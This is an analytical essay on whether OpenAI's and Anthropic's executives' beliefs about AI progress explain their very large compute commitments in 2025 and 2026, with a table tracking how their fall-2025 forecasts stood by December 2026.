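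Dwarkesh Patel, the interviewer, objected that someone who expected a country of geniuses within three years should buy far more compute. Amodei answered that the industry was doing roughly that. He estimated that it was building 10 to 15 gigawatts in 2026 and tripling the amount each year, which would lead to about 300 gigawatts in 2029. A single company that bought on the same assumption could still go bankrupt before then.

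Amodei's forecast was, if anything, earlier than OpenAI's, which put a fully automated AI researcher in March 2028, though the two companies were predicting different things, so the dates aren't strictly comparable. Amodei was nonetheless the more cautious buyer. He thought buying too much compute would hurt more than buying too little, and Altman thought the opposite.

Despite Anthropic's caution, its contracts had grown to a face value of $671.5 billion by November 2026, close to OpenAI's $730.4 billion, according to AIStockWire's tally. Anthropic's sales had also grown enormously by then, which explains the increase better than a change in Amodei's beliefs about AI.

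### Demand, better models and AGI

OpenAI's executives may have expected demand for their existing models, much better models within about two years, or AGI by a particular date. Each belief would lead a company to order compute somewhat differently.

A company that believes in its current products will order more compute after a shortage, from suppliers that can deliver it soon. OpenAI did this with CoreWeave and Amazon, but those contracts made up only a small part of the $1.4 trillion total.

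A company that expects better models will order computing capacity for when those models should be ready, even if its latest release disappoints. Most of OpenAI's large deals fit this pattern. Its plans grew fastest in the weeks after GPT-5's poor reception, and the new capacity was due from late 2026 onward. But data centers take so long to build that a company expecting only steady sales growth would have ordered for the same dates.

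The evidence that an AGI deadline drove the growth is weakest. In January 2025, Altman told Trump that AGI would arrive during his term, which ends in January 2029. In October, OpenAI aimed to have an automated researcher by March 2028. These dates are close enough that Altman's timeline doesn't seem to have changed much during the year, so it can't explain why OpenAI's plans grew from 10 gigawatts to 30. Altman and Pachocki also said on the livestream that they now thought of AGI as a process lasting several years rather than a single moment.

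OpenAI's research goals don't require close to 30 gigawatts either. Altman wrote that the first milestone, an AI system as useful as a research intern, would run on hundreds of thousands of GPUs. At the power draw of Nvidia's 2025 systems, half a million GPUs would need roughly 0.7 gigawatts, or 0.8 with cooling. The automated researcher might need many times more, and Pachocki said using entire data centers on an important scientific problem would be reasonable. But most of the planned compute makes sense only if OpenAI expected to sell AI to a very large number of people.

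In Rev's March 2026 transcript *Altman speaks at BlackRock's US Infrastructure Summit*, Altman described a business that sells intelligence by the meter, like electricity, and has to build far ahead of its revenue. Such a business needs models to keep improving and getting cheaper, but it doesn't depend on AGI arriving in any particular year.

The order of events fits a belief that models would get better more closely than a belief that AGI would arrive by a particular date. But OpenAI's executives had believed since at least 2023 that models would get better. That belief can explain why they wanted far more compute than they could afford throughout 2025, but not why their commitments nearly tripled between January and November.

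### The forecasts in 2026

By early December 2026, some of the forecasts that Altman and Pachocki had made in the fall of 2025 had come due.

| Forecast from fall 2025 | Due | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Annualized revenue above $20 billion | End of 2025 | Met |
| AI research intern | September 2026 | Met, according to OpenAI |
| AI begins to make small discoveries | 2026 | Exceeded in mathematics |
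| Revenue of $100 billion a year | 2027 | About $50 billion, annualized |
| Automated AI researcher | March 2028 | Not yet due |
| AI makes medium or larger discoveries | 2028 | Already happened in mathematics |
| Revenue of hundreds of billions of dollars | 2030 | About $50 billion, annualized |

The forecast for discoveries was too cautious in mathematics. In November 2026, OpenAI released AI solutions to what the researcher Sophie Huiberts called the two big open problems in optimization, the study of finding the best choice under given limits. A proof made with AI also settled the Riemann hypothesis that month. A year earlier, Altman had spoken only of glimmers of new science in GPT-5 and a chance that GPT-6 could "really do it".

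Results in the natural sciences were harder to judge. Anthropic said in September that about 950 of its Claude agents had found a new enzyme system in DNA databases. But a scientist who had worked on the subject in Copenhagen told CNN that the finding was essentially the same as unpublished work his team had shared with Claude.

In a September 2026 post called *Research acceleration*, OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of creating an automated research intern. OpenAI set the goal and judged the result itself, so the details matter more than the announcement. In October, its agents, working without help, completed an estimated 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. On the 2025 livestream, Pachocki had said that models could already handle tasks of about five hours, but he meant contests such as the informatics olympiad.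 Real research was evidently harder for the models, though they were improving at it quickly.

The record on revenue is also good so far. *Sam Altman says OpenAI has $20B ARR* (Bort, 2025) quotes Altman's forecast that revenue would "grow to hundreds of billion" by 2030. To get from $20 billion at the end of 2025 to even $200 billion five years later, OpenAI needed to grow about 58 percent a year. It grew 150 percent in the first eleven months of that period, so it now needs only about 40 percent a year. To reach the $280 billion that it forecast in February for 2030, it would need a little over 50 percent a year.

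The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was roughly unchanged between late September and late November 2026, though OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. Revenue would have to double in 13 months to reach an annualized $100 billion by the end of 2027. Altman had told Kantrowitz that OpenAI would have twice the revenue if it had twice the compute, which is hard to reconcile with two flat months while new chips were arriving. But two months is a short period, and ChatGPT's weekly users rose from 1 billion to 1.2 billion in the two months to November, according to Sacra.

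OpenAI also kept running short of compute. In Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* (spring 2026), Brockman said the company didn't have enough even for its two top priorities, a personal assistant and an AI that solves hard problems. His account suggests that the 2025 orders weren't excessive for the near term, but it offers little evidence about capacity that won't open until 2028 or later.

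### Accurate forecasts and motives

The mathematical results of 2026 show that Altman was right to expect much better models, but not that this expectation led him to sign the deals. He could have made the same forecast and bought compute mainly because suppliers were offering generous terms. Similarly, if progress had stalled in 2026, that wouldn't have shown he was insincere in 2025.

The commitments may also have helped make the forecasts come true. Altman said in March 2026 that OpenAI was using the Abilene site to train what he hoped would be the best model in the world. OpenAI had that site because Musk turned it down and Oracle was willing to build it. If a model trained there turned out well, Oracle's financing would be part of the reason, whatever OpenAI's executives believed when they agreed to rent the site.

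Comparisons with other companies are better evidence about the role of beliefs than the outcome is. Amodei expected powerful AI at least as early as Altman did but initially ordered less compute. Nadella didn't expect AGI "anytime soon" but agreed to supply OpenAI with $250 billion of cloud services. So believing AGI was near wasn't enough to lead to the largest commitments, and companies could make very large deals without believing it.

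OpenAI's internal forecasts from the first half of 2025 would be much better evidence of what led to the deals. If planned compute rose after staff tested a particular model, while suppliers' terms stayed the same, the deals should be credited far more to new evidence of capability. If it rose only after Oracle, Nvidia or AMD made an offer, they should be credited to the financing. OpenAI has not published the forecasts or the dates when its executives revised them.
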